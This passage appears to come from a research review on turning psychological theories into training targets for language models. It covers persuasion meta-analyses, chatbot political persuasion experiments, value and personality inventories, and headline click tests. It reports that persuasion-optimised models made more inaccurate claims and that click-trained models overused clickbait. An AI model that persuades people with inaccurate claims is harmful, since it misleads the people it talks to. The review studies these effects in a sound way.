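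O'Keefe and Hoeken also calculated a 95% prediction interval for each choice, the range where the effect in a new, similar study would plausibly fall. A confidence interval only gives a range for the average effect. In 34 studies, for instance, messages that told a story were slightly more persuasive than messages that didn't, with an average r of 0.07. The confidence interval ran from 0.03 to 0.11, so stories very probably have an advantage on average. But the prediction interval ran from −0.11 to 0.24, so the story could easily do worse in the next study. If the effects follow a bell curve, the story would do worse in about one study in five.

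| Choice of style | Studies | Average *r* | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stressing gains rather than losses | 165 | 0.02 | −0.15 to 0.18 |
| Telling a story | 34 | 0.07 | −0.11 to 0.24 |
| A strong rather than a weak threat | 48 | 0.10 | −0.40 to 0.55 |
| Humour | 58 | 0.12 | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| More rather than less evidence | 31 | 0.23 | 0.04 to 0.40 |

For 28 of the 30 choices, the interval included effects in both directions. The exceptions were giving more evidence and a technique called disrupt-then-reframe, though only 14 small studies had tested the latter.

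The typical interval ran from −0.16 to 0.37, which in terms of d is an average of about 0.2 with a standard deviation slightly under 0.3. These figures are close to the invented ones for the parcel company, whose rule was backwards in a quarter of settings.

Developers often write more careful rules than "always tell a story". Wang and Ge's rule, for example, favoured explanations only when the complaint was mainly about procedure. O'Keefe and Hoeken found little sign that such conditions make an effect larger or more consistent. The prediction intervals included both directions for 97% of the 93 average effects they examined under one condition, and for 99% of the 214 under two. Even when they picked the single condition with the largest effect for each choice, r rose by a median of only 0.06.

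A defender of these theories can reply that researchers have tested the wrong conditions. An early theory held that stressing losses works better for promoting tests that detect disease, and stressing gains works better for promoting behaviour that prevents it. A later version held that the better choice depends on how risky the behaviour seems. O'Keefe and Hoeken accept that subtler theories like this could change their conclusions, though they say the evidence does not clearly support this one. Only nine of the 30 meta-analyses had enough studies to examine two conditions at once.

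Some of the variation may also come from the messages used. Most experiments represent each style with a single message, so the results depend partly on the quirks of those two messages. O'Keefe and Hoeken compare this to studying sex differences with one man and one woman. These quirks could explain inconsistent results even if the theory is right, but a label based on the theory could still be wrong for the particular answer a user reads, because that answer has quirks too.

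O'Keefe and Hoeken stress that a small effect means the two messages persuade about equally well, not that persuasion fails. Both messages may work. A small advantage can still matter in a close election, so they advise message designers to "play the odds" and choose the style that does better on average. They also warn that the other style will sometimes win, but a preference label can't include that warning.

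### A language model as the listener

In *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models*, Ju, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested eleven persuasion strategies on language models without assuming that any strategy was better than the others. The strategies came from psychology and communication research and included repetition, flattery and appeals to authority or scarcity.

The test used false versions of simple facts, such as that Eugen Roth worked in Paris, when he worked in Munich. A model used one of the strategies to write a message supporting the false version. A listener model read the message and then answered a question about the fact. If it answered "Paris", the strategy had succeeded. To make training data, Ju and colleagues used the same model as persuader and listener.

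They started from 3,000 facts, left out any on which every strategy succeeded or every strategy failed, and sampled five pairs of one successful and one failed message for each of the rest. They then used DPO to train the model to prefer the successful messages. The candidates therefore came from the theories, and the labels came from the listener's answers. This improves on theory-derived labels in one respect, because a strategy could fail. But no people took part, so the labels contain information only about the listener model.

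The table shows how often three models accepted the false fact before training, with each model playing both parts.

| Strategy | Llama | Qwen | Falcon |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.0% | 44.4% | 68.1% |
| Repetition | 26.0% | 55.3% | 73.1% |
| Scarcity | 41.6% | 46.1% | 69.3% |
| Authority | 32.9% | 42.1% | 61.5% |
| Flattery | 20.8% | 34.1% | 65.5% |

Repetition raised acceptance by 11 points in Qwen and lowered it by 3 in Llama, while scarcity raised it a lot in Llama and hardly at all in the other two models. A theory about people can't explain these differences, which must come from how the models work and how their developers trained them. Because each model both wrote and read the messages, a low score could mean that it argued badly or that it was hard to convince.

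A strategy can also succeed for reasons unrelated to the psychology behind it. Scarcity is supposed to work on people because they want what they might miss, which is hard to apply to a factual question such as where Eugen Roth worked. A language model predicts text from the text that came before, so a message that keeps mentioning Paris may make "Paris" a more likely answer without changing much else. In one check, Ju and colleagues reworded the question and acceptance fell for every model, which fits this explanation.

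The results could therefore have been the same whether all eleven theories were true of people or all were false. Nobody compared the simulated participants with real people here, and whether they can ever stand in for real people is a broader question.

Training had mixed results even when measured by the listener's acceptance rate. When Ju and colleagues let the model choose its strategy, acceptance rose from 29.0% to 30.2% for Llama and from 68.1% to 69.6% for Falcon, but fell from 44.4% to 40.8% for Qwen. With 1,919 test facts, the two gains are small enough to be chance. When the researchers told the model which strategy to use, Llama improved on all eleven strategies, but Qwen got worse on seven.

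In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) built the theories into the listener instead, a language model with a hidden personality and rules for how to react. One rule comes from research on inoculation, the idea that people who have resisted an argument become better at resisting it. If the persuader uses a strategy more than twice without progress, the listener becomes permanently resistant to it. Liu and colleagues say they adapted the concepts from psychology but chose the specific rules, such as the limit of two, themselves.

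After each turn, they asked the listener three yes-or-no questions, including whether it felt more open to the proposal than before. For each question, they subtracted the probability of "no" from the probability of "yes", then averaged the three results. The reward was half the change in this average since the previous turn, so a rise from −0.2 to 0.3 gave a reward of 0.25. They combined this with a reward for the final decision. The trained model got full acceptance in 52.5% of test conversations, compared with 35.8% for the best version trained without the questions.

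These scores show that a model can learn to do well under the rules its developers wrote. If real people tolerate hearing an argument five times, or lose patience after hearing it once, the model will have learned the wrong limit but will still score well in the simulation.

### Eight prompts tested on 76,977 people

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) tested theories of persuasion on people. In three experiments, 76,977 adults in the UK rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, then rated it again after a conversation with one of 19 language models. The statements covered 707 issues, and the conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

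Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned each conversation one of eight prompts. The basic prompt only told the model to be as persuasive as possible. Five of the others each described one approach:

- giving facts and evidence;
- telling stories;
- pointing out that other people agree;
- moral reframing, which connects the policy to the listener's own moral values;
- deep canvassing, which draws out the listener's views before making any argument.

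Another prompt combined techniques from parliamentary debates, and the last described all these approaches and let the model choose.

The information prompt worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points on average, compared with 8.3 for the basic prompt, which used no theory. The next-best prompt beat the basic one by 1.4 points, while moral reframing and deep canvassing did significantly worse than the basic one. A developer who had used moral reframing or deep canvassing to label answers as better would have trained the model towards a style that was less persuasive than the basic prompt.

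This doesn't refute the original research on those two strategies. Canvassers developed deep canvassing for doorstep conversations, and a chatbot may carry it out badly or run out of time after spending several turns on questions. But a developer needs to know whether a strategy works when a model uses it, and the experiment is better evidence of that than the original studies.

Personalisation had little effect, as with the tutors matched to learning styles. Hackenburg and colleagues tried giving the model each person's initial opinion and the reasons for it. They also tried training the model on data that included this information along with traits such as age, education and political party. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than one point.

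### Whether information is the reason

The success of the information prompt agrees with O'Keefe and Hoeken's finding that giving more evidence was one of the few choices with a consistent advantage. Hackenburg and colleagues also counted the checkable claims in each conversation. Prompts that produced more claims tended to persuade more. The correlation was 0.76, and each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. But with only eight prompts, the correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.05 to 0.99. The prompts also differed in ways other than the number of claims.

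A later experiment, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), gives more direct evidence by comparing AI models with elite competitive debaters. The AI moved opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, and wrote 294 words per reply to their 54. The researchers then limited the AI to replies about as long and as slow as the debaters', and its lead over the same debaters, who had since received hours of coaching, disappeared. This shows that quantity matters, but the limit changed length, speed and information together, so the experiment can't show which mattered most.

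Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested the same information prompt with other models on two American issues. In their first experiment, with 12,988 participants, the prompt had no overall advantage over a plain instruction to persuade. With GPT-4.1, the share of people the conversation won over fell from 17.1 to 12.7 percentage points. With the three other models, it rose slightly, by amounts that could be due to chance. Chen and colleagues conclude from both experiments that the prompt makes Claude and Grok more persuasive and GPT less persuasive.

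The two results are hard to reconcile, because OpenAI's models were among those that gained most from the information prompt in the *Science* study. But two issues are a small sample, and Chen and colleagues' main figures count only whether people ended up on the chatbot's side, which misses smaller shifts. If the difference is real, "more information persuades better" is another rule that holds on average but fails in some settings, and whether it holds depends partly on the model.

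### What the information prompt did to accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues had a language model with web search check 466,769 claims from their conversations, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. It rated 81% of the claims as accurate. But for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, one of the most persuasive models, the share was 62% with the information prompt and 78% with the others. GPT-4.5 was also less accurate with the information prompt, by 14 percentage points in one experiment and 10 in another.

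The errors were probably a by-product of making so many claims. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to use invented information, it made more false claims but didn't persuade people any better. Conditions with more false claims weren't more persuasive either, once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims.

A strategy can therefore pass an outcome test and still be a bad alignment target. The information prompt changed people's opinions, but a developer that also wants its model to be accurate has to measure accuracy separately.

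### Training on measured changes of opinion

A developer can train a model directly on how far people's opinions moved, without relying on the theories. Hackenburg and colleagues did this with a reward model trained on 56,283 conversations to predict the change in opinion. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect.

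Using a reward model made two open models 2.3 points more persuasive but lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. The reward model had learned only what moved opinions, and the replies it scored highest contained more claims. Training the same models to imitate the most persuasive conversations had no significant effect on persuasion, but it raised accuracy by 4.9 points.

In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) built preference pairs from Anthropic data in which people rated their support for a claim before and after reading an argument for it. Each argument's score was the final rating minus the initial one. When the scores of two arguments for the same claim differed by more than 2 points, the higher-scoring argument became the preferred answer.

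Suppose one reader moves from 2 to 5 after argument A, and another stays at 6 after argument B. The scores are 3 and 0, so A is labeled as preferred. But the second reader already agreed and had little room to move. If the readers had swapped arguments, the label might well have been reversed.

A calculation with invented figures illustrates how often this kind of label would be wrong. Suppose argument A moves people 0.2 points further than B on average, and individual changes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point. With one reader per argument, as in the parcel company's case, A gets the higher score only 56% of the time. Keeping only pairs whose scores differ by more than 2 points raises this to 63% but discards about five pairs in six. To get the label right 90% of the time without discarding any pairs, the developer would need more than 80 readers for each argument.

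Most of these errors are random, unlike those caused by a wrong theory, so more pairs would help. But the pairs need to include many arguments that share something the model can learn, and a strict filter leaves fewer such arguments.

Dalmiere and colleagues tested the result on 835 people in the United States, who read texts on ten political issues. They took a small model trained on conspiracy websites, trained it to imitate the arguments in Anthropic's data, and then trained it on the pairs using IPO, the variant of DPO with a stopping point. Imitation training increased the average change in opinion from 0.10 to 0.18 on their scale, and training on the pairs increased it only slightly further, to 0.185 (d = 0.03).

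Readers also varied widely around these averages. After the final stage, the standard deviation of the change was 0.25, which was larger than the average change. Among people who read neutral texts, it was 0.15. Each person's score was an average over ten issues, so ratings of a single issue would vary more.

Dalmiere and colleagues suggest that the model had already learned most of what it could from the data through imitation, since the pairs came from the same arguments. Noisy labels are another possible reason, but the experiment can't separate the two. The experiment also doesn't rule out a benefit from the pairs. With about 175 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly −0.18 to 0.24, which includes d = 0.2, the typical effect size in O'Keefe and Hoeken's review. The study was not preregistered.

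## Inventories of values and personality as training targets

Some of the theories that developers have turned into alignment targets describe what people value, how they judge right and wrong, and how their personalities differ. A developer who uses one only has to claim that an answer expresses certain values or a certain personality, not that it will calm, teach or convince anyone. Theories of persuasion, by contrast, predict which of two messages will work better, and an experiment can show that the prediction is wrong.

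### Values, moral foundations and traits

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values lists ten: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence (care for the people close to you) and universalism (concern for everyone and for nature). Schwartz arranges them in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting values on opposite sides. People who care a lot about power, for example, tend to care about achievement too and to give universalism a low priority. A later version divides the circle into 19 narrower values.

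Moral foundations theory, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt helped develop, traces moral judgements to a few evolved concerns. *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models* (2025) lists care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Psychologists call the first two "individualizing" and the other three "binding", because those three hold groups together.

The PATS tutor used the Big Five personality traits to choose teaching strategies. A trait is a pattern of thinking, feeling or behaving that stays fairly consistent over time and across situations, as Soto explains in *Do Links Between Personality and Life Outcomes Generalize?* (2020). Researchers arrived at these five traits by studying which descriptions of people go together in questionnaires and everyday language.

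### From an inventory to a reward

In *Value FULCRA* (2024), Jing Yao and colleagues made an early attempt to train a model towards Schwartz's values. They collected model answers, labelled each with the values it expressed, and used these labels to train an evaluator to score new answers. Their training method, BaseAlign, rewards the model for answers whose scores are close to a target profile.

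In an invented example, an eighteen-year-old asks whether to leave the family shop and study abroad. The evaluator scores two replies from −1 to 1 on only two of the ten values, self-direction and tradition. The last two columns give each reply's distance from two possible targets, each written with the self-direction score first and the tradition score second.

| Reply | Self-direction | Tradition | Distance from (0.6, 0.2) | Distance from (0.4, 0.4) |
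|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go abroad | 1 | −0.5 | 0.81 | 1.08 |
| Stay with the shop | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.72 |

With the first target, the model gets a higher reward for telling the student to go. If the developer changes each number in the target by 0.2, the model gets a higher reward for telling the student to stay.

According to *Model vs. User* (2026), fine-tuning on data like this shifts models towards a target profile but fixes that profile at training time. Newer methods are designed to keep it adjustable. *Model vs. User* sets the values during the conversation, without further training, and *VALUEFLOW* (2026) also aims to make values steerable. *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation* (2025) works on the model's internal activity. It prompts a language model to write 100 sentences that promote one of Schwartz's values and 100 that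 resist it, then uses the contrast for steering. The target therefore depends on how accurately a language model can represent Schwartz's values in those sentences.

For moral foundations, the training data is mostly text, such as Twitter and Reddit posts, that annotators have labelled with the foundations it expresses. A developer could train a classifier on these labels and use its output as a reward. *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models* found that models trained for this task still detect foundations better than large language models that are only prompted, so a developer who asks a chatbot to label the text should expect more errors. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) uses short moral scenarios to find directions in a model's internal activity, steers the model along them, and measures the effect with questionnaires written for people.

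In *BIG5-CHAT*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) made preference pairs for personality. They started from 846,304 Facebook posts paired with the writers' Big Five scores and trained five models, one per trait, to write like people who score high or low on it. These models then influenced another model's choice of words as it replied to lines from 10,000 social situations. They generated a high and a low reply for every trait in each situation, or 100,000 replies in all. To train a more open model with DPO, they marked the high-openness reply as preferred, and to train a less open one they reversed the marks, so "preferred" means only "closer to the requested trait".

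Training added little on the largest model Li and colleagues tested, which had 70 billion parameters. Before DPO, when they told the model which trait level to show, it averaged 5.0 out of 5 on a personality questionnaire for high levels and 1.6 for low ones. After DPO, it averaged 5.0 and 1.4. They also named the trait and its level in the prompt when they tested the trained models, so the instruction may account for most of these scores.

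### How well the descriptions replicate

Research on the Big Five replicates much better than most social science. In *How Replicable Are Links Between Personality Traits and Consequential Life Outcomes?*, Soto retested 78 published links, such as those between conscientiousness and job performance, using a median sample of 1,504 people. 87% of the retests found a significant effect in the expected direction, and the effects were typically 77% as strong as the originals. Both percentages are far higher than SCORE's.

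Soto then checked whether the links held across groups of the 6,126 Americans. Of the 293 links large enough to matter for men or women, 11% differed meaningfully between the two, and none had opposite directions. Most links also held across age and ethnicity. Many links became much weaker when Soto controlled for the other four traits, because the traits overlap.

These are good results for a description of people, though the Association for Psychological Science's *New Replicability Project Bolsters Research Correlating Personality Traits and Life Outcomes* notes that the data came from online panelists who reported on themselves at a single time. Someone in a cheerful mood may describe both their personality and their life more favorably. The links were also found in people, so they don't show what else changes when a developer trains a model towards a trait.

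The best-known claim about moral foundations is that the political left and right weigh them differently. In a 2009 study of 1,548 people, those on the right gave more weight to the binding foundations (*d* = 0.52), and those on the left gave more weight to care and fairness (*d* = 0.43). *Many labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues) retested this claim and 27 other psychological findings, using samples from 36 countries and territories. Of the 28 findings, 54% replicated, and the median effect fell from 0.60 to 0.15. The political difference replicated in a sample of nearly 7,000 people but was smaller, at 0.29 for the binding foundations and 0.27 for care and fairness.

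So the claim is true, but the difference is a little over half as large as it first seemed. If people split evenly into two camps, a *d* of 0.29 means that a random person on the right gives the binding foundations more weight than a random person on the left about 58% of the time. If a developer wanted a model that can write as a conservative, and always marked the answer with more loyalty and reverence as preferred, the model would write a caricature, for the same reason that the parcel company's model explained far too often.

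The 2009 paper also reported that liberals and conservatives use different moral words, which matters more for language models because they learn from text. Frimer (2019), in *Do liberals and conservatives use different moral languages?*, replicated that analysis twice and extended it six times. On average, 30% of the results replicated, and the effects were 38 times smaller than the originals. People's answers to a moral questionnaire therefore show their politics more clearly than their moral words do.

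### Whether a questionnaire measures the same thing everywhere

Klein and colleagues found that results depended more on which effect they tested than on where they tested it, and differences between Western and other samples were small. But even if an effect holds in many places, a target based on a country's values also needs a questionnaire whose scores mean the same thing in each country.

Psychologists test this in steps, first checking that the same questions group together in every country, so that a question about following customs goes with other questions about tradition in both Poland and Peru. They then check that each question is equally closely tied to its value in every country, which lets them compare correlations. To compare averages, they also need people who care equally about tradition to give the same answer wherever they live. This last condition fails if, for example,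 everyone in one country agrees that they follow customs because it would be rude to say otherwise, which makes that country look more traditional than it is.

*Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values* (2022) tested the questionnaire for the 19-value version of Schwartz's theory in 49 cultural groups, and almost all the values passed the first two steps. The values also fell around the circle in exactly the order the theory predicts, a result few theories in this field could match.

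The country averages are less reliable. BaseAlign took its country targets from the European Social Survey, which uses an older questionnaire with 21 questions, as Cieciuch and Davidov (2012) note in *A comparison of the invariance properties of the PVQ-40 and the PVQ-21*. Several studies have found that this version doesn't measure values the same way across countries, so its scores may not be comparable. In the family shop example, a shift of 0.2 was enough to reverse the reward. If a translation quirk moved a country's target that far, the model would favor the wrong answer on every similar question from that country.

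The original moral foundations questionnaire has bigger problems, because its five foundations don't reliably appear. *Remapping the foundations of morality* (Zakharin and Bates, 2021) used samples totalling 11,496 people and found that none of the existing models fitted the answers well, but a model with seven foundations did. The new model kept care and fairness but separated loyalty to one's clan from loyalty to one's country, and purity from sanctity. In a dataset with a single "loyalty" label, standing by a cousin and saluting the flag get the same label, so a model trained to express more loyalty might do more of both.

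Short versions of the questionnaire have also failed in translation. *Moral Foundations Questionnaire and Moral Foundations Sacredness Scale* (De Buck and Pauwels, 2023) did not find the five foundations in 1,496 students' answers to a Dutch version. In *Moral foundations are better predictors of belief in COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, the care questions had a reliability of 0.37 among 227 Iranians, where 1 is perfect consistency, so the researchers had to merge them with the fairness questions. Results can also differ between groups within a country. PsyPost reports that Davis, Rice and colleagues found the theory did not replicate well among Black people in the United States.

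Supporters of the theory have responded with a revised questionnaire, the MFQ-2. *Validation of the moral foundations questionnaire-2 (MFQ-2) in Germany* (Musa, Müller and Hopp, 2026) treats it as an improvement and presents a registered plan to test a German version on about 1,200 people. The revision may solve the problem for new research, but not for datasets that have already been labeled.

### Whether the structure carries over to a model

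Schwartz's circle and the Big Five both summarise how questionnaire answers vary from person to person. A language model is not a population of people, so its answers may not vary in the same ways.

Many measurements assume that a model's values are organized the way people's are. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) describes 106 models that answered questions from the World Values Survey, an international opinion poll, about 31.8 million times in total. The researchers marked each question as counting for or against one or more of Schwartz's ten values, then added up the answers to get ten scores per model in each context. This calculation would also produce ten scores for a model that answered at random, so the scores alone can't show that a model's values form the circle Schwartz described in people. Testing that requires checking whether the values that go together in people also go together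 in the model. *Beyond Value Benchmarks* (2026) examines how models' values are structured using Q-sorts, in which respondents rank statements against one another.

Li and colleagues did compare how the five traits correlate in models and in people. Agreeable people, for instance, tend to be more conscientious. The trained models matched the human correlations better than models that were only prompted, especially when the training consisted of imitating the replies. This is probably because agreeable people, who were often conscientious too, wrote many of the "high agreeableness" posts, so a model that copied their writing would pick up both traits. This is an advantage of using human text over a list of adjectives.

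Li and colleagues also tested their models with two standard questionnaires, the BFI and the IPIP-NEO, which should roughly agree because they measure the same traits. After DPO, their smaller model scored 3.5 on the BFI when trained for high neuroticism and 1.1 when trained for low. On the IPIP-NEO, the scores were 3.8 and 3.7. The training therefore appears to have worked well when measured with the BFI but to have made almost no difference when measured with the IPIP-NEO. A developer who used only the BFI would have missed this mismatch. The larger model scored 5.0 and 1.1 on both questionnaires, so the mismatch may be a weakness of small models.

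Some questions on personality questionnaires make little sense for a model because they ask about things it doesn't do, such as attending parties. For the same reason, Li and colleagues criticise prompts that tell a model it is "the life of the party". A model's answer to such a question shows which answer it has learned to associate with extraverts, but is weaker evidence of how it will treat a customer.

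### The argument that replication is irrelevant

A developer could reply that a moral target doesn't need any of this evidence. The argument has two premises:

1. A target states what a model ought to do.
2. No experiment can refute a statement about what someone ought to do.

If both are true, failed replications leave the target untouched.

The argument works best for a target such as "be polite". The first premise fits because this is plainly an instruction, and the second fits if the developer values politeness as a form of respect. An experiment in which blunt replies sold more hotel rooms would give such a developer no reason to change the target.

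But nobody can train a model on the word "polite" alone. Someone has to decide which of two replies is more polite, and that depends on how people take them. Suppose a developer labels replies that use first names as more polite because they seem friendly, but customers in another country find first names rude. The principle would still hold, but new data could show that the labels are wrong for that country. The first premise is true of the written principle but false of the labels, because they also contain a claim about what politeness looks like.

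The first premise is only partly true of the target "be polite because it calms angry customers", even as a written principle, because the principle includes a causal claim. The second premise still holds, strictly speaking, because a large experiment showing that politeness makes angry customers angrier would not contradict the words "be polite". But that result would remove the developer's only stated reason for politeness, and a developer who wants calm customers should then train the model to do something else.

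The developer could keep the rule and justify politeness as a form of respect instead of a way to calm people. That is legitimate, but it is a different target and needs different labels, because respect calls for politeness toward every customer, not just angry customers whom politeness calms.

Asking developers in advance what they would do if the experiment did not support the target helps show whether the target is a norm or rests on a causal claim. If they would change nothing, it is a norm, and replication matters only for how they measure it. It rests on a causal claim, however it is worded, if they would drop it. The rule for hotel replies rests on a causal claim, since nobody thinks that a complaint about slow service morally requires more rational cues than emotional ones.

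Targets based on inventories usually combine a norm, such as "a model for Polish users should share Polish values," with a description, such as "these ten numbers are Polish values." Surveys can refute only the description. The target in *BIG5-CHAT* is almost entirely descriptive, because Li and colleagues wanted to simulate human personality realistically, so evidence about how personality shows in language bears directly on whether they succeeded.

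### What an accurate map leaves undecided

If Schwartz's circle held perfectly in every country and every model, a developer could use it to predict that a model which gives more weight to tradition will probably give less to self-direction, but not to decide how much weight either should have. The targets (0.6, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.4) are both consistent with the circle, but models trained on them would give the student opposite advice. The circle also includes power among its ten basic values, though many developers would want a model to seek as little of it as possible.

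Using a national average is still a normative choice, because it assumes that a model should reflect the people it serves. That assumption can be hard to defend when those people disagree. If half a country would tell the student to go and half would tell them to stay, the average profile lies between the two, and the model might get its highest reward for vague advice that neither half would give. An average also includes whatever prejudices are common in the country.

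*Model vs. User* accepts that there is no single correct answer to which values a model should express. A model might share the user's outlook so that its advice fits their life, or it might present opposing views, because hearing the reasons for them can make people less hostile to their ideological opponents. The second suggestion still depends on a causal claim, so a developer who trains on it would need to know whether the effect replicates.

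*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) shows how easily a measurement can be treated as a norm. It tested models on 116 short moral scenarios that a representative sample of Americans had already judged. Each company's larger and more capable models were further from the Americans' answers than its smaller ones. That looks like a failure of alignment if models ought to judge as the average American does, but it could be an improvement if the average American is sometimes wrong.

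## Headlines: training on clicks and on tested explanations

A developer can record what people do and train a model on that, without using theories or inventories. For example, a publisher can show visitors different headlines for the same article and label the one with the highest click rate as preferred. This label doesn't depend on whether any published finding replicates.

### The Upworthy archive

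Upworthy, a US website founded in 2012, tested every article this way. According to *When curiosity gaps backfire*, one of its first successes was a video of Zach Wahls speaking about family. Under the new caption "Two Lesbians Had a Baby and This is What They Got", it attracted 17 million views.

*The Upworthy Research Archive* (Matias, Munger and colleagues, 2021) presents the records of 32,487 tests from January 2013 to April 2015. The tests compared 150,817 combinations of headline and image, which Upworthy showed about 538 million times. Whenever a browser loaded a page, the software picked one version at random. Editors watched the clicks, stopped the test when they were satisfied, and chose a version to publish.

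The archive is huge, but each test is small. *LOLA* (2024) counts 17,681 tests of headlines, with an average of 4.37 headlines each and 3.7 million clicks in total, or about 48 clicks per headline. At that level, two equally good headlines would differ in clicks by 14% or more about half the time, so many labels for close pairs are wrong, though mostly at random.

A researcher later noticed that some tests had shown one version far more often than another. Matias, Munger and colleagues (2024), in *Author Correction*, flagged 7,004 tests, or 22%, run between 25 June 2013 and 10 January 2014. They think a cache, which stores copies of pages to cope with heavy traffic, served everyone the same headline until the copy expired, then switched to the next. A headline could then win because it ran at an hour when people clicked more. They advise researchers to leave these tests out of causal analyses.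 *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026), which studies language models as stand-ins for headline tests, excludes the flagged ones.

The archive's team alerted seven groups that had published causal research with the data. Matias (2024) reports that the groups reran their analyses without the flagged tests and that none of their findings changed materially. Matias adds that a finding based on more than 25,000 experiments would be hard to overturn with a few thousand more.

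### How "shocking" spread

Wang, Sudhir and Zhou trained a model on Upworthy's results. In the 2026 version of their paper, *From What Works to Why It Works*, they report that ordinary fine-tuning raised the share of generated headlines containing "shocking" from 0.7% to 43.7%. Sudhir (2026), in *Engaging Content, Not Clickbait*, reports that ordinary DPO made clickbait phrases 10 to 25 times as common. The model also overused a few words and almost stopped using rarer ones.

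A mild preference for "shocking" among readers could have caused this rise, which multiplies the odds of the word by about 110. If β was 0.1, the DPO formula gives that increase for a reward gap of 0.47, which means that headlines with "shocking" won about 62% of comparisons.

Most features of a headline matter less than that. *Linguistic effects on news headline success* (Gligorić, Lifchits and colleagues, 2023) analysed 24,333 pairs of Upworthy headlines with a logistic regression, whose coefficients can be read as reward gaps. The largest, 0.24, was for words such as "I" and "my". Other things being equal, a headline with such a word beat one without it about 56% of the time, the same win rate as explanations had in the parcel company's case. The rate was 54% for negative emotion words, a list that includes "shocking". Even though clicks are real behaviour, training on them can turn a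 slight advantage into a fixed habit.

### Adding explanations to the clicks

Wang and colleagues' remedy is to give the model reasons why some headlines win. One test in Sudhir's slides compared two headlines about the death penalty. The first, about the $3 million cost of an execution, got 19 clicks from 3,017 views. The second, about the execution of innocent people, got 26 from 2,974. The method has four steps:

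1. A reasoning model reads a small batch of such pairs and proposes hypotheses. For this pair, it might suggest that people in danger attract more readers than sums of money do, or that longer headlines win.
2. The researchers test each hypothesis across the full training data, by checking whether it improves the headlines that a model generates.
3. A search through combinations of the surviving hypotheses picks the best set.
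4. Fine-tuning is conditioned on this set, written as text and called K.

The second step is needed because the first can produce explanations for differences that are only noise. Sudhir presents the death penalty example as a 38% gain from framing, but two equally good headlines would differ by at least that many clicks about a third of the time.

In ordinary DPO, the model learns how likely each headline should be given the article, but here it learns this given both K and the article. Wang and colleagues explain that β limits how far the model moves from its starting point, while K affects the direction. For instance, if K includes advice to build a headline around a protagonist, the model can probably account for some of the wins that way, so training pushes it less toward the word "shocking".

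The guided model used less clickbait and hyperbole and kept a wider vocabulary, although K did not target any of these directly. Human evaluators preferred its headlines 38% of the time and those of the ordinary fine-tuned model 31.5% of the time. The guided model won about 55% of the judgements that favoured one of the two, a modest lead. The gains were largest when training data was scarce.

The December 2025 version, *Why it Works* (Wang, Sudhir and Zhou, 2025), compares the hypotheses to "theory-based constraints". The revision instead calls them knowledge that the method discovers in the test data.

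### What testing the hypotheses can establish

This procedure protects a developer against a weak literature because it drops ideas that don't improve headlines, even famous ones, and can include ideas nobody has published. Wang and Ge's hotel rule was never tested this way.

But the hypotheses were both generated from and tested on Upworthy's experiments, so this is not replication in new settings. Sudhir (2026), in *Improving GenAI Content by Teaching AI the Why*, describes the results as "generalizable principles", which would need evidence from other audiences and periods. Even Upworthy's audience changed from day to day. Its staff told Matias and colleagues that when an article about a celebrity spread widely, that celebrity's fans could make up most of the participants in whatever test was running. Other publishers then copied Upworthy's style, and in 2016 Facebook reduced the reach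 of such headlines, so a technique that worked in 2013 may be less effective now.

In *Words That Work*, Batista and Ross used a language model and psychology experiments to generate hypotheses from headline tests, then tried some of them on other A/B tests and on social media posts. Mentioning multimedia, such as videos, significantly increased engagement in one domain and significantly decreased it in another. A label based on the multimedia hypothesis would have been backwards in the second domain, even though the hypothesis came from tens of thousands of experiments.

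A hypothesis can also describe how to write clickbait. In *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026), an AI system proposed that headlines with words such as "secret", "never told" and "shocking" are more likely to win. Such words may well attract more clicks, so the hypothesis could pass a test based only on clicks. Wang and colleagues' method might reject it, depending on how their test measures headline quality.

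### Journal findings where there are no tests

Sudhir suggests that companies without A/B tests could take their knowledge from journal results or managerial experience. This would remove the second step, the method's main protection against false hypotheses.

Gligorić and colleagues registered eleven hypotheses about wording, drawing on earlier research and a pilot sample of Upworthy tests, and then checked them on new tests. Seven of the eleven held up. They included all four that the pilot data had clearly supported, but only three of the seven that rested mainly on earlier research.

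The literature also gave conflicting advice about length. Studies of Twitter had found that shorter posts did better, but at Upworthy longer headlines won slightly more often. A company that relied on the Twitter finding would have wrongly taught its model to prefer shorter headlines. Even the correct features did not predict much, since a model fitted to the pilot data picked the better headline in only 54.4% of new pairs.

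Wang and colleagues' comparison isn't encouraging either. Their method improved every measure at once, but using human expertise in place of the discovered hypotheses did not.

Journal findings are still a reasonable source of candidates. A company could write down ten and run a few tests before using any. If it can't run tests, it would do better to put the findings in a prompt than in training labels, because an editor can delete a line from a prompt if the finding turns out to be wrong.

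### Meta's ad text

Meta has trained a model on clicks to rewrite advertisers' text, and then tested it on real users. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes the model, AdLlama. The researchers built about seven million preference pairs from past ads that had the same image and targeting but different text, and marked the version with the higher click rate as preferred. A reward model trained on these pairs picked the preferred text in about 57% of new pairs.

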